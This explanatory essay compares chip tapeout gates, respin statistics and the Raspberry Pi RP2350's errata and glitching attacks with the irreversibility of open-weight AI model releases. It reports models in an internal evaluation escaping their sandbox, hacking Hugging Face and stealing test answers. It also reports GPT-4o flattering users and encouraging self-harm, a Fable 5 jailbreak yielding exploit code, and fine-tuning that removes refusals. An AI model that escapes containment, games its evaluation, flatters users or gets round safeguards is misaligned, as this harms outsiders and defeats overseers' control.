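# Chip tapeout gates and the release of AI model weights

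## What a tapeout and a weight release commit their makers to

An AI developer that has finished training a model must decide how other people will use it. The developer can keep the model on its own servers and let users send in requests, which makes it a hosted model. Or it can publish the model's weights, the trained numbers that, together with the program that runs them, make up the model. This is an open-weight release, and it lets anyone download, run and change the weights. One good reason to publish is that a university can then study and adapt a model it could never pay to develop. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

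Nobody can take back a model's weights once they are released. In July 2025, about a week before OpenAI was due to publish its first open-weight language model since 2019, its chief executive, Sam Altman, delayed the release for more safety tests. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes his reason: "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, a research leader at the company, who wrote that "this one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI could not retire the model later, as it retires hosted ones. OpenAI released the weights in August.

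Chip companies have long faced a decision that looks similar. Engineers can change a chip design while it is still a set of files. Once they send it to the factory, a step called tapeout, they can correct it only through limited workarounds or by paying for a new version, so chip teams require tests and signatures first. Whether a weight release should have a similar gate (conditions to meet, and a person or body able to refuse) depends partly on how alike the two commitments are.

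### From specification to shipment

A chip begins as a specification of what it must do, how fast it must run, how much power it may draw, how large it may be and how it connects to its surroundings. Architects then divide the work among blocks of circuitry, and engineers describe each block in a language such as Verilog, which resembles a programming language but defines hardware. Synopsys' *What is ASIC Design?*, an introduction from a large maker of chip design software, sets out these first steps (an ASIC is a chip built for one particular purpose). Verification comes next, though in practice it overlaps with writing the design code. Engineers simulate the code, test it in as many situations as they can plan for, and compare its behaviour with the specification. Teams also hold formal reviews. The online guidelines *Chip Tapeout Design Flow* treat the review of the design code as complete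 only when every block has passed.

Software then turns the design code into a list of logic gates and their connections, and other tools place those gates on the silicon and route the wires. The result is the physical layout, the shapes that the factory will print. BLU's *Silicon Design* (2019), an engineer's talk, lists the checks at this point: whether signals arrive on time, whether the list of gates still matches the design code, whether the layout matches the list, and whether the layout obeys the factory's design rules.

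If the answers are yes and the responsible people sign off, the design goes to the factory, a step called the tapeout. The factory makes a mask set, the patterned plates that print the design onto silicon, and uses it to produce the first samples. Meanwhile, the chip team writes the low-level software and test programs it will need when the samples arrive. The factory produces wafers, discs that each hold many copies of the chip, and testers mark the defective copies before the wafers are cut up. After packaging and more tests, the chip enters what AnySilicon's *ASIC Design Flow* calls the production ramp, when output increases to volume manufacture.

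A mistake gets more expensive to correct at each of these steps, mainly because every step builds on the ones before it. An error in the specification takes only an edit to fix if somebody spots it that week. If it turns up in simulation, engineers have to change the design code and rerun the tests. ChipEdge, a company that trains chip engineers, estimates that this takes an afternoon of coding, which is probably too low for the harder bugs. After layout, engineers also have to update the gates and wiring and repeat all the checks. After tapeout, the error is in the masks, so the team needs new masks for every layer that changes, another pass through the factory and another round of sample tests. Engineers can also observe less by then, since a simulator can display any signal in the design while a finished chip shows only what its pins and built-in test circuits bring out. After shipment,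 the maker has to pay for all of this and also has customers with faulty parts.

### Tapeout is not release

A chip's tapeout can come long before its launch, as with Tesla's AI5, a chip for the company's self-driving systems. Elon Musk called the design "finished" in July 2025 and "almost done" in January 2026, according to a timeline in Electrek. The tapeout came on 15 April 2026. Nam (2026), in *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*, reported that Samsung's version did not reach tapeout until July. TechNode's *Tesla completes AI5 chip tape-out to be manufactured by TSMC and Samsung* (2026) put full mass production in 2027, about a year after the first tapeout.

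During that year the maker can still keep every flawed sample to itself. The tapeout commits the maker's own money and time to masks, manufacturing and the wages of a team that waits for results. If the first samples fail, the company orders a respin, a further round of manufacturing with changed masks, and customers get their chips late. A company can plan for this setback. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys says in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that some large chipmakers allow for as many as four respins. Chips reach customers only after a second decision, made by people who already have working silicon.

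So a chip company commits itself twice, first when it risks its own resources on a design and again when it releases the product to other people.

### What an AI developer has made by the time it decides

A language model is a neural network made of many layers of simple processing units. The weights are the strengths of the connections between those units. Developers train the network by showing it examples and adjusting the weights when its output is wrong. The first and largest stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors, according to Bengio and colleagues. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained to respond in a particular way.

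Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour or abilities. Developers use it to make a base model follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. A hospital might use it to adapt a general model to medical notes. Fine-tuning takes far less data and computing power than pre-training, so many people can do it, and a person who has the weights can also use it to remove the refusals.

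Users of a hosted model can reach it only through the provider. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that a provider can monitor requests, limit their number and block a user at any time. The provider can also correct the model for all users of the service by replacing the weights. Users have less privacy and stability, however, because the provider sees what they send and may change the model without telling them. Someone who runs a downloaded copy avoids both problems, but the provider can't monitor that use. Several arrangements lie between these two, but the most important distinction here is whether outsiders hold the weights.

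### The two candidates for tapeout's counterpart

If tapeout is the point at which a maker commits money and months to a design it can no longer change cheaply, then the start of a large training run resembles it more than the release does. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), from Hugging Face, a company that builds and hosts open models, describes how a small team there trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, on 11 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). Before the main run, the team tested its choices in small experiments and changed nothing in a proven design until a test had shown that the change helped, a rule chip engineers would recognise. Dobson's *What training a world-class LLM looks like* reports that these experiments and debugging took over 160,000 hours of processor time, more than half as much as the final run.

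A serious bug still got through. After a trillion tokens, the model was performing worse than it should have, and the team traced the problem to what jianyuh (2025), in *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note*, calls a subtle bug in the code that splits the model across processors. The team restarted training from the beginning, which was in effect a respin.

The team lost little computing time, though. Dobson's figures imply that the final run took less than 320,000 processor-hours. If each token took about the same computing time, the discarded trillion tokens, an eleventh of the total, took under 30,000, less than a fifth of what the team had used for experiments and debugging. The team could stop so early because engineers can measure a model while it is still in training. They can also save the weights at intervals, so that a crash loses only the work since the last saved copy. Argonne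 National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) teaches this, along with automatic restarts, as a standard part of keeping a long run going. A chip team has to wait for the factory to finish before it can test a sample.

Saved copies don't help against a mistake present from the first step, and such mistakes are apparently common. In *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, Dwarkesh says a main cause is design choices that break causality, letting later words in a text leak into the prediction of earlier ones. A run that finishes properly can also produce a model that isn't worth having. According to Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with the full power of a new supercomputer and got a model that, in Lockwood's judgement, wasn't very good. OpenAI announced the model's retirement two months after launch and shut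 it down three months after that. The loss was large, and OpenAI bore most of it.

An open-weight release puts copies into the hands of outsiders, as a shipment of chips does, but the developer gives up more control than a chipmaker. A chipmaker can end the supply by stopping shipments, because nobody else has the masks and the factory. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) observes that once people have downloaded weights, they can copy, modify, host and redistribute them where the developer cannot see it. To do the equivalent, a chip company would have to give each customer the design files and a factory. Hardware requirements do limit the use of the largest models. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally required at least $200,000 worth of processors. That restricts who can run the model on their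 own equipment, but does little to restrict who can keep it and pass it on.

The comparison with tapeout is still useful, partly because tapeout and release are each the last point at which a correction is easy, and partly because waiting keeps the choice open while going ahead closes it. A team that holds its design back this week can tape out next week. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about models: a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. This is a reason to have a gate, but it does not settle how strict the gate should be, because a delay also withholds the model from people who would have used it well.

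The AI developer has the easier decision in one respect: it can test the exact weights it will publish, while a chip team at tapeout has to rely on simulations because the chip does not exist yet. But the developer cannot so directly test everything that other people will make from the weights. It also has no equivalent of the chip team's chance to test first samples privately after tapeout, before the public uses the product.

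### Three meanings of "irreversible"

People call both tapeouts and weight releases irreversible, and they can mean at least three things by it.

| Meaning | Chip example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Costly to redo | A respin, with new masks and another pass through the factory | Hugging Face's restart of SmolLM3 after a trillion tokens |
| Impossible to repair in place | A circuit error in a finished chip that no software can work around | A flaw in weights that users have downloaded and the developer cannot update |
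| Impossible to recall | Chips resold through dealers to owners whom the maker cannot trace | Published weights that people have stored on their own machines |

The chip and the weights differ in a way the second row doesn't show. Nobody can rewire a faulty chip, but someone who holds a copy of the weights can fine-tune it or replace it with a better version. The developer can no longer repair that copy. The provider of a hosted model can give a fix to every user at once, as Tse and colleagues note, while a fix for an open-weight model works only where downstream users choose to adopt it. Some users won't learn of the fix, and those who want the flaw have good reason to keep the old copy.

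Recall also differs in degree. Each chip a maker gets back reduces the number in circulation. With weights, the developer and hosting sites can only stop supplying the model. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual malicious users, but a motivated person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere and make any number of copies from it.

A product can be irreversible in one of these senses and not in the others. GPT-4.5 was very costly to redo, but OpenAI could withdraw it within months and leave no outside copies, because no outsider had ever held the weights. A faulty chip that is still in the maker's laboratory may be costly to redo and impossible to repair, but there is nothing to recall. The developer of a small open-weight model may be able to train a replacement in a few weeks for a modest sum, but the flawed version will stay in circulation for as long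 as anyone keeps a copy.

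## How often chips need a respin, and what can be fixed without one

Most chip designs need at least one respin, even though their makers test them at length and sign off before tapeout. The main evidence is a survey that Siemens EDA, a large supplier of chip design and verification software, runs every two years with the Wilson Research Group. According to Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, only 5% of respondents on IC/ASIC projects (chips manufactured to a fixed design) reported first-silicon success in 2026, meaning that the first version of the chip was good enough to go into production. The figure for 2024 was 14.4%.

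### How far to trust the 5%

Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study*, an overview of the findings, reports 604 participants. Of these, 284 worked on FPGAs, chips that customers configure after manufacture, so new designs don't need new masks. The 5% comes from the other 320 participants, so it represents about 16 people. Chance could shift that figure by two or three percentage points, much less than the fall since 2024.

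The choice of participants is a bigger problem, because many of them worked on processors, graphics chips and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right. Siemens says this fits the growth of that part of the industry, but also that outside sources don't confirm the exact mix. The 5% figure is therefore not a good estimate of the chance of success for a team designing a simple sensor chip.

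The earlier figures are higher, but only some are comparable. Siemens' *Part 12* (2021), a post on the 2020 survey, reported first-silicon success for 32% of projects. The matching post two years later, also called *Part 12*, reported 24%, compared with about 30% over the previous twenty years. Siemens then changed how it found participants. According to its *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*, the company recruited from industry lists until 2022, including the members of its training site, the Verification Academy. From 2024 it used a firm that supplies survey participants and screened them for relevant experience.

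| Survey | First-silicon success | Projects behind schedule | Source of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 32% | 68% | Industry lists |
| 2022 | 24% | 66% | Industry lists |
| 2024 | 14.4% | 75% | Sample provider |
| 2026 | 5% | Most | Sample provider |

Results from 2024 onward are therefore not directly comparable with those from 2022 and earlier. People who join a website about verification may well work on better-verified projects than the average engineer, in which case the change of method alone would have lowered the success rate. Siemens has also given conflicting accounts of the 2024 survey. Its *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report*, which presents the 2024 results, describes the older method, a random sample from industry lists. The methodology paper is probably the better guide, since Siemens wrote it to explain the change. According to that paper, many participants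 skipped certain questions in 2024, but few did in 2026.

Siemens writes the survey questions, analyses the answers, and sells tools meant to prevent respins. Flaherty, in *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*, quotes a Siemens manager, Abhi Kolpekwar, who used the falling figures to introduce a new set of verification tools. The company left its account team's customer list out of the 2024 sample to reduce bias. It had the same commercial interest during the twenty years when it reported a steady rate of about 30%, so that interest alone doesn't explain the fall.

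It is also unclear what respondents mean by success. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Trouble Ahead For IC Verification*, Matt Graham of Cadence, a competitor of Siemens, says that every systems company (one that builds chips for its own products) has told him at some point, "If we can fix it in software, it's not a bug." An engineer at such a company might report a success where a chip vendor would report a failure. Semiconductor Engineering also notes that some companies that design advanced chips for their own use budget for a respin from the start, so a second version doesn't always mean that something went badly wrong. The survey's count of manufacturing rounds is therefore only a rough guide to how many serious flaws got past sign-off.

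Despite these doubts, most projects had to change the chip after a tapeout that a team of specialists had approved. Even at the old first-time-right rate of 30%, about seven in ten did. The gate may still have prevented other respins, but nobody counts those. Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* reports that projects using formal verification (mathematical proof that a design has a stated property) and other advanced methods needed fewer respins in 2024. One would expect this result, but the evidence is weak because the teams that use these methods may also be better in other ways, and Siemens sells them the tools.

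### What gets past the checks

The most common cause of a respin is a logic or functional flaw, meaning that the circuit doesn't do what its users need. SemiWiki, a trade site, put the share at about 50%, apparently based on the 2022 survey. Tuning of analog circuits, which handle continuously varying voltages rather than only ones and zeros, contributed to 41% of respins in 2020. Flaws in safety features contributed to 11% and flaws in security features to 10%. These shares total more than 100% because one respin often corrects several flaws.

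Harry Foster, who leads the survey at Siemens, found that the newest manufacturing processes accounted for only about 16% of the analog problems, and that almost every older process had them too. In the 2022 survey, nearly half of the designs with fewer than a million gates, which is small for a modern chip, had respins because of analog flaws. So a team can't assume that using an old process and a small design will prevent a respin.

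Since then the list of causes has grown. Clarke reports that in 2024 logic errors were still the most common cause but were stable or falling, while problems with reliability, safety, security and yield (the share of working chips on each wafer) were rising. Siemens' account of the 2026 survey adds firmware (the low-level software that runs on the chip), power, clocking and timing.

Many logic flaws go back to the specification. Arturo Salz of Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that "60-plus percent" of respins came from specification issues, meaning both misreadings and changes made mid-project. Frank Schirrmeister, also of Synopsys, has put the figure at 70%. Both are probably too high as shares of all respins, because Siemens asks about root causes only for logic and functional flaws, and among those it lists design errors ahead of changing, incorrect or incomplete specifications.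 Specification errors still matter, because a test that compares a chip with its specification will pass a chip that correctly implements a wrong specification. Ashish Darbari, who runs the verification company Axiomise, says in the same article that teams often fix a tapeout date before they have written clear requirements.

A chip can also fail when all of its parts are correct. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes projects in which the product fails under real conditions even though each block works, the tests reach their coverage targets and the software starts up in emulation. Suppose one team verifies the power-saving mode and another verifies the security check. Each may have assumed, without writing it down, that the chip never goes to sleep during a check. Nobody then tests that case, and the problem first appears when a sample chip does this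 in the lab.

Siemens avoids attributing the falling success rate to a single cause. Brian Bailey, who wrote Semiconductor Engineering's *Tape-Out Failures Are The Tip Of The Iceberg*, makes the same point in a comment under the article and adds that companies may have been cutting costs during a slow period for the industry. Foster has elsewhere blamed inexperience, since carmakers and internet companies now design their own chips without decades of practice. All of these explanations are plausible, and the survey cannot distinguish between them.

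### New wiring or a full new mask set

The cost of a respin depends heavily on which layers of the chip have to change. The factory first builds the transistors in the silicon, then adds several layers of metal wiring on top. If engineers can correct a flaw by changing the wiring alone, they need new masks only for the metal layers they change. Chip teams call this a metal spin. If the transistors have to change, engineers may need a whole new set of masks.

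A metal spin is quicker as well as cheaper. The factory can hold back some wafers after making the transistors, then add only the wiring when the new masks arrive. Designers also prepare for a metal spin by scattering unused gates, called spare cells, across the layout before tapeout. If someone later finds a logic error, engineers can wire a few nearby spares into the circuit without changing the transistors. This works for small corrections, but not when the fix needs more gates than there are spares within reach, a larger memory, or a different kind of analog circuit. Spare cells make a respin cheaper, but the respin is still necessary because they can't fix chips that the factory has already finished.

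Chipmakers commonly change the digit in a chip's stepping when they change only the wiring, and the letter when they change the transistors. So A1 is A0 with some new wiring, and B0 is a more thorough redesign.

Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* (2025) says that a mask set costs tens of millions of dollars at 3 nanometres, one of the most advanced processes in use. The post also says that a single respin on such a process can make a company miss an entire product cycle, because launch dates for chips are tied to those of phones, vehicles and data centres. Siemens has a reason to stress the danger, since the post ends by promoting the company's own tools.

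The RP2350, a small processor from the British computer maker Raspberry Pi, sells for as little as 80 cents. At that price, a $20 million mask set would use up the revenue from 25 million chips. Makers of such cheap chips therefore stay on older processes, where masks cost far less, and can afford to correct a product several times. Raspberry Pi corrected the RP2350 several times and documented its flaws unusually openly, so the chip is a good example of what each kind of repair can and can't do.

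### A flaw in the input pins

Raspberry Pi launched the RP2350 in August 2024 with the A2 stepping. According to a reader's comment under Hackaday's *Hardware Bug In Raspberry Pi's RP2350 Causes Faulty Pull-Down Behavior* (2024), developers had received samples of A0 and A1 before the launch.

Within the month, Ian Lesnet of the hardware company Dangerous Prototypes found a fault in the pins that connect the chip to its surroundings. When nothing drives an input pin, a resistor inside the chip is supposed to pull its voltage down to zero, so that the program reads a 0. On the A2, a pin that had been at 3.3 volts dropped only to about 2.2 volts when Lesnet disconnected it. It stayed there, so a program waiting for a button to be released might wait forever.

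Raspberry Pi listed the fault in the chip's datasheet as erratum E9. Errata are a maker's published notices of known errors, usually with advice on how to avoid them. They are the cheapest response to a flaw because the chip itself doesn't change, but they help only the engineers who read them, and only as far as the maker understands the problem. The first version of E9, published in August, linked the fault to the internal pull-down resistors. A week later, Hackaday's *The Worsening Raspberry Pi RP2350 E9 Erratum* (2024) reported that Lesnet had produced the same fault with those resistors switched off, and that Dangerous Prototypes had put deliveries of two products on hold. Hackaday's *Raspberry Pi RP2350-E9 Erratum Redefined As Input Mode Leakage Current* (2024) describes how Raspberry Pi had rewritten the erratum by 20 September. The fault was actually a leak of up to 120 microamps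 whenever an input pin's voltage sat between a clear 0 and a clear 1. An engineer who relied on the first version could have designed a board that still had the fault.

Raspberry Pi also suggested a firmware workaround. The program switches on the pin's input circuit just before it reads the pin and switches it off afterwards, so the leak has too little time to affect the reading. This is good enough for a button, but a software repair can use only the controls that the designers built into the hardware. One of the main reasons to choose the RP2350 is its programmable input/output blocks, small controllers that run the pins at high speed without the main processor. These blocks cannot switch the input circuit on or off.

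The remaining option was to change the circuit board by adding an external resistor of 8.2 kilohms or less to each affected pin. This overcomes the leak, holding the pin at just under 1 volt even at the full 120 microamps, whereas the internal resistor let it float at 2.2 volts. Lesnet chose this solution. It requires an extra part for every affected pin, and each resistor draws about 0.4 milliamps while its pin is high, which is a lot for a device that has to run for months on a small battery. It also does little for someone who already has a finished product without the resistors.

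Raspberry Pi's engineer Luke Wren attributed the fault to a circuit block from an outside supplier. Another commenter on Hackaday's first article said that the usual digital simulations model such resistors very poorly, which may be why the error got through. Testing a physical sample would have been more likely to reveal it. One reader wrote there that they had reported odd pin behaviour shortly before the launch, and that some trouble with the A0 prototypes made sense in hindsight. If that is right, people had seen the flaw in physical samples before the chip went on sale but didn't recognise it.

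Raspberry Pi went on selling the A2. *RP2350 now available to buy*, its announcement of the chip's general sale in March 2025, didn't mention E9. A reader's comment below the announcement quotes an interview in which the chief executive, Eben Upton, said the company had considered waiting for a corrected version, but demand was "crazy" and the issue affected only a minority of potential users. That is close to a waiver, a decision to proceed although one condition is not met. The decision was defensible, since buyers could read the erratum and choose another chip, but some readers objected that a product announcement should mention such a well-known fault.

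### Repairs that go around a flaw or switch it off

Some circuit errors in larger processors can also be worked around by updating the microcode, a table inside the processor that lists the simpler steps making up each complicated instruction. Makers design these processors to load corrections to the table when the computer starts. If an instruction gives a wrong result, an update can make the processor calculate it in a different, usually slower, way. Millions of computers can receive the correction with their ordinary software updates.

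A microcode update disappears when the power goes off, so the computer has to load it again at every start. It can't change circuits that work without microcode, and many simple instructions go straight to such circuits. The processor also has little room for corrections. Small microcontrollers like the RP2350 generally have no updatable microcode.

Makers can also let customers switch off a faulty feature, which Raspberry Pi needed after a public contest. In 2024 it offered $10,000, later $20,000, to anyone who could read a secret from the chip's one-time-programmable memory, a small store for keys and security settings in which each bit can change only once. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*, which announced the results in early 2025, describes four successful attacks, all requiring physical access to the chip. The company paid the full prize for each.

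Marius Muench attacked the command that restarts the chip over USB. Muench placed code in the chip's working memory, then sent an ordinary restart command while briefly lowering the supply voltage so that the processor skipped one instruction. This made the chip perform a different kind of restart, which begins at an address the sender chooses, and run Muench's code without checking its signature. Device makers can fix this flaw, erratum E20, by setting a permanent switch that disables that kind of restart, if they don't need it.

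Another flaw, E21, was more awkward to avoid. Hextree, a security company that Raspberry Pi had hired to examine the chip, used electromagnetic pulses to get past the protection on the one-time-programmable memory. Device makers can block this attack by disabling the chip's USB bootloader, the program that accepts new firmware over a cable, but they can then no longer use it to update their devices, including with later fixes.

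This sort of repair works well when the faulty feature is optional, but a customer who bought the chip for that feature is left with a less useful product. The device maker must also be able to reach each device to set the switch, which is easy on the production line but much harder once the devices are in people's homes.

### Flaws in the code that runs first

A processor needs instructions as soon as it gets power, before it has loaded any software. It takes them from the boot ROM, a small program that the factory builds into the chip's wiring. On a secure chip, the boot ROM also checks that the firmware has a valid signature, so that nobody can replace the firmware with their own version. No update can change the boot ROM, because it is part of the wiring. This is deliberate, because an attacker could otherwise rewrite the signature check.

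Kévin Courdesses bypassed this check on the RP2350. When the chip starts, the boot ROM copies the firmware into memory, calculates a short numerical fingerprint from it and compares the fingerprint with the signature. Courdesses ground away part of the chip's package and fired a laser pulse at the back of the silicon, precisely timed to hit just before the calculation. The fault made the boot ROM calculate the fingerprint from other data the attacker had supplied. If that data was genuine signed firmware, the check succeeded and the chip ran the attacker's unsigned code.

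A firmware update doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker's code runs in place of the firmware. A switch doesn't prevent it either, because the vulnerable step is the security check itself. Raspberry Pi listed the flaw as E24 and said that no mitigation was available, though a future stepping would probably address it.

Flaws of this kind can also lie in fixed circuits that run early. At startup, the RP2350 reads its security settings from the one-time-programmable memory. To detect interference with the power supply, it also reads a known value, 333333 in hexadecimal, close to each important reading and checks that the value is correct. Aedan Cullen noticed that if the memory loses power, it may keep returning the last value read from it. Cullen cut the power just after the chip had read the known value, and the chip then took 333333 for its security settings too. That value switches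 on a pair of processor cores with debugging allowed, regardless of the owner's settings, so Cullen could then easily read out the secret. This flaw, E16, had no mitigation either.

These two flaws hardly affect a hobbyist, because an attacker needs physical access to the device and, for Courdesses' method, a laser. But they defeat the purpose of the security features for a company that sells strangers devices with valuable keys stored inside. Until a new stepping arrived, such a company could only accept the risk or buy a different chip.

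### The corrected chip and the ones already sold

Raspberry Pi announced the A4 stepping on 29 July 2025 (CNX Software, *Raspberry Pi RP2350 A4 stepping fixes E9 GPIO Erratum, glitching bugs*, 2025), eleven months after Lesnet's discovery. A respin can take less time, but the company was also working on the security flaws, and it first made an intermediate version, A3, to test some of the corrections.

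A metal spin was enough to fix the pin fault, though readers on Hackaday had guessed that it would require a B0. heise online's *Raspberry Pi has revised the RP2350 microcontroller* explains that the manufacturer changed only the metal layers above the transistors. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* includes a picture showing every place where the two versions differ. Most of the changes form a dense block at the bottom of the chip, where the new boot ROM is. The factory was therefore able to replace the boot ROM's code, which no update could change, by altering the chip's wiring.

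| Flaw | Who found it | Remedy on the A2 | In the A4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E9, leaking input pins | Ian Lesnet | Firmware workaround for some uses, or external resistors | Fixed |
| E16, false security settings after a power cut | Aedan Cullen | None | Fixed |
| E20, restart at an attacker's address | Marius Muench | Switch off that kind of restart | Fixed |
| E21, unlocked one-time-programmable memory | Hextree | Switch off updates over USB | Fixed |
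| E24, laser attack on the signature check | Kévin Courdesses | None | Fixed |
| Secrets visible under an ion beam | IOActive | Store secrets in coded form | Not fixed |

The flaw in the last row is in the memory cells. Using a focused ion beam, a laboratory instrument for examining and altering chips, the security company IOActive could tell whether either of two neighbouring cells held a 1, but not which one. Raspberry Pi therefore suggested storing every secret bit as a pair, either 0 and 1 or 1 and 0, because this method can't distinguish the two pairs. IOActive believes the technique would work on all memories of this type, including those in other companies' chips. Raspberry Pi also left several lesser errata unfixed because they had workarounds and a proper fix would have required a complete redesign.

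Buyers could switch easily because the A4 fits the same boards and runs the same software, and boards designed with the extra resistors can keep them. Raspberry Pi withdrew the A2 by ending production and taking unsold chips back from its distributors, but the announcement didn't mention a recall. The old wiring remained in the more than half a million boards that Raspberry Pi had already sold with the chip, and in other companies' products.

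Raspberry Pi withdrew the older versions of the chip gradually. It said its own Pico 2 boards would switch to the A4 "eventually" and would use up about 30,000 of the intermediate A3 chips. One customer commented that a reseller would offer boards with the A4 only after selling its stock of the A2. A mark on the chip shows which version it is, but buyers can't easily check it when ordering online.

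Hackaday readers had argued in 2024 about whether the pin fault justified a recall. One thought it certainly did, because ten inputs would mean ten extra resistors and too much power. Another thought the problem was easily solved in a chip that costs less than a dollar. Raspberry Pi's choice suggests that it agreed with the second reader. That seems reasonable for the pin fault, since products that already had the resistors worked properly. The case for that choice is weaker for E16 and E24, because owners of old chips had no remedy and attackers could learn what to try from the published descriptions. Upton defended the openness in a reply to a reader, arguing that pretending everything is fine does not work when attackers already know about a flaw.

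Makers cannot change the transistors, wiring or boot ROM in a chip somebody has already bought, but they can work around many errors with software or by giving up a feature. They can also correct the next batch. These remedies are a large part of why the industry can accept a tapeout gate that most designs pass with a flaw still in them. If a release gate for model weights were no more reliable, far more would depend on what the developer could still do after the release.

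## What can be undone at each level of access to a model

A developer can restrict a model to its own staff, let anyone download the weights, or choose a level of access in between. What it can later undo depends mostly on whether the weights have left the servers it controls. Withdrawing a model means no longer supplying it, while recalling it would mean retrieving or disabling the copies that other people already hold.

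| Level of access | Repair | Watch use | Cut off a user | Withdraw | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No outside copies |
| Selected partners, through the maker's servers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No outside copies |
| General hosted access | Yes, for all users at once | Yes, mostly with automatic tools | Yes, by account | Yes | No outside copies |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Yes, but each customer's version separately | Yes, including the training examples | Yes, by account | Yes | No outside copies |
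| Open weights | Only for people who install the fix | No | Only on paper, through the licence | Only from the maker's page and hosts that cooperate | No |
| Stolen or leaked weights | No | No | No | Only from hosts that cooperate, if the copy is public | No |

### While the weights stay with the maker

Internal use is the easiest level to reverse, because the only users are employees and the developer can stop the model. Even so, a model used only internally can harm outsiders. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) describes an internal evaluation at OpenAI in July 2026. The models under test found an unknown flaw in another company's software, got out of their sealed environment and moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with an internet connection. From there they broke into Hugging Face's servers and stole the answers to the test they were taking.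 Shutting the models down could not undo the break-in, and a gate that applies only at release comes too late to prevent an accident of this kind.

At the next level, the developer gives access to a few chosen partners. Anthropic does this with Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with the public Claude Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), only a small number of trusted organisations received Mythos 5 at its launch, for use in defensive cybersecurity. The developer knows who these users are and can end one partner's access without affecting the others. This holds only if the partners reach the model through servers, because a thief could steal weight files from a partner that has them.

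A model on general hosted access may have hundreds of millions of users, too many for the developer to know, so the developer relies on automatic checks. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for and block dangerous requests and answers. The developer can replace a classifier without retraining the model. Fable 5, for example, launched with a very broad biology classifier. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it to let more harmless questions through. The company argued that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

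An open-weight developer can't start with strict filters and relax them later. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who holds a model can easily disable a filter that sits outside it.

Monitoring a hosted model also means keeping records of its users. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round the safeguards. The company admits that this policy has hurt it somewhat with customers.

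A developer can also repair a hosted model by going back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. After its release, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. It didn't need to understand the cause first, because it still had weights that had worked acceptably. For a chipmaker, the equivalent would be to turn every A1 in its customers' hands back into an A0 overnight. The rollback made up for OpenAI's own checks, which had failed to stop the update.

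OpenAI has no such remedy for gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it published that August after Altman's delay. Casper and colleagues report that it is downloaded from Hugging Face over 3 million times a month.

Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model. The customer supplies examples, and the developer runs the training and keeps the resulting version on its own servers. Solaiman and colleagues note that fine-tuning can override a model's safeguards even when the customer means no harm. Fine-tuning also makes repair slower. If a thousand customers have their own versions, rolling back the original model doesn't fix any of them, and the developer has to retrain and retest each version or switch it off. However, the developer can inspect the training examples before using them.

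### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The provider of a hosted model can fix it quickly, but can also make it worse just as quickly without telling anyone. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and made its first correction a day later. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that after researchers and developers accused the company of sabotage, it dropped a policy that had secretly limited the use of Fable 5 for AI research.

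On 12 June, Anthropic received a directive from the US government. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department now required a licence to export either model to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Whatever the legal basis for treating access to a hosted model as an export, Anthropic complied. A provider can block any account, but it can block a particular group only if it can identify the group's members. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone in the world. Its other models stayed available.

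The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). With the right wording, they got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic thought the order was disproportionate. In its own tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic wanted its product back, which gave it an interest in this account, but the account is specific enough for others to check.

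Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Strictly speaking, this was a withdrawal, since customers had no copies to return. It was also complete, because without copies they could not use the models once Anthropic had switched them off.

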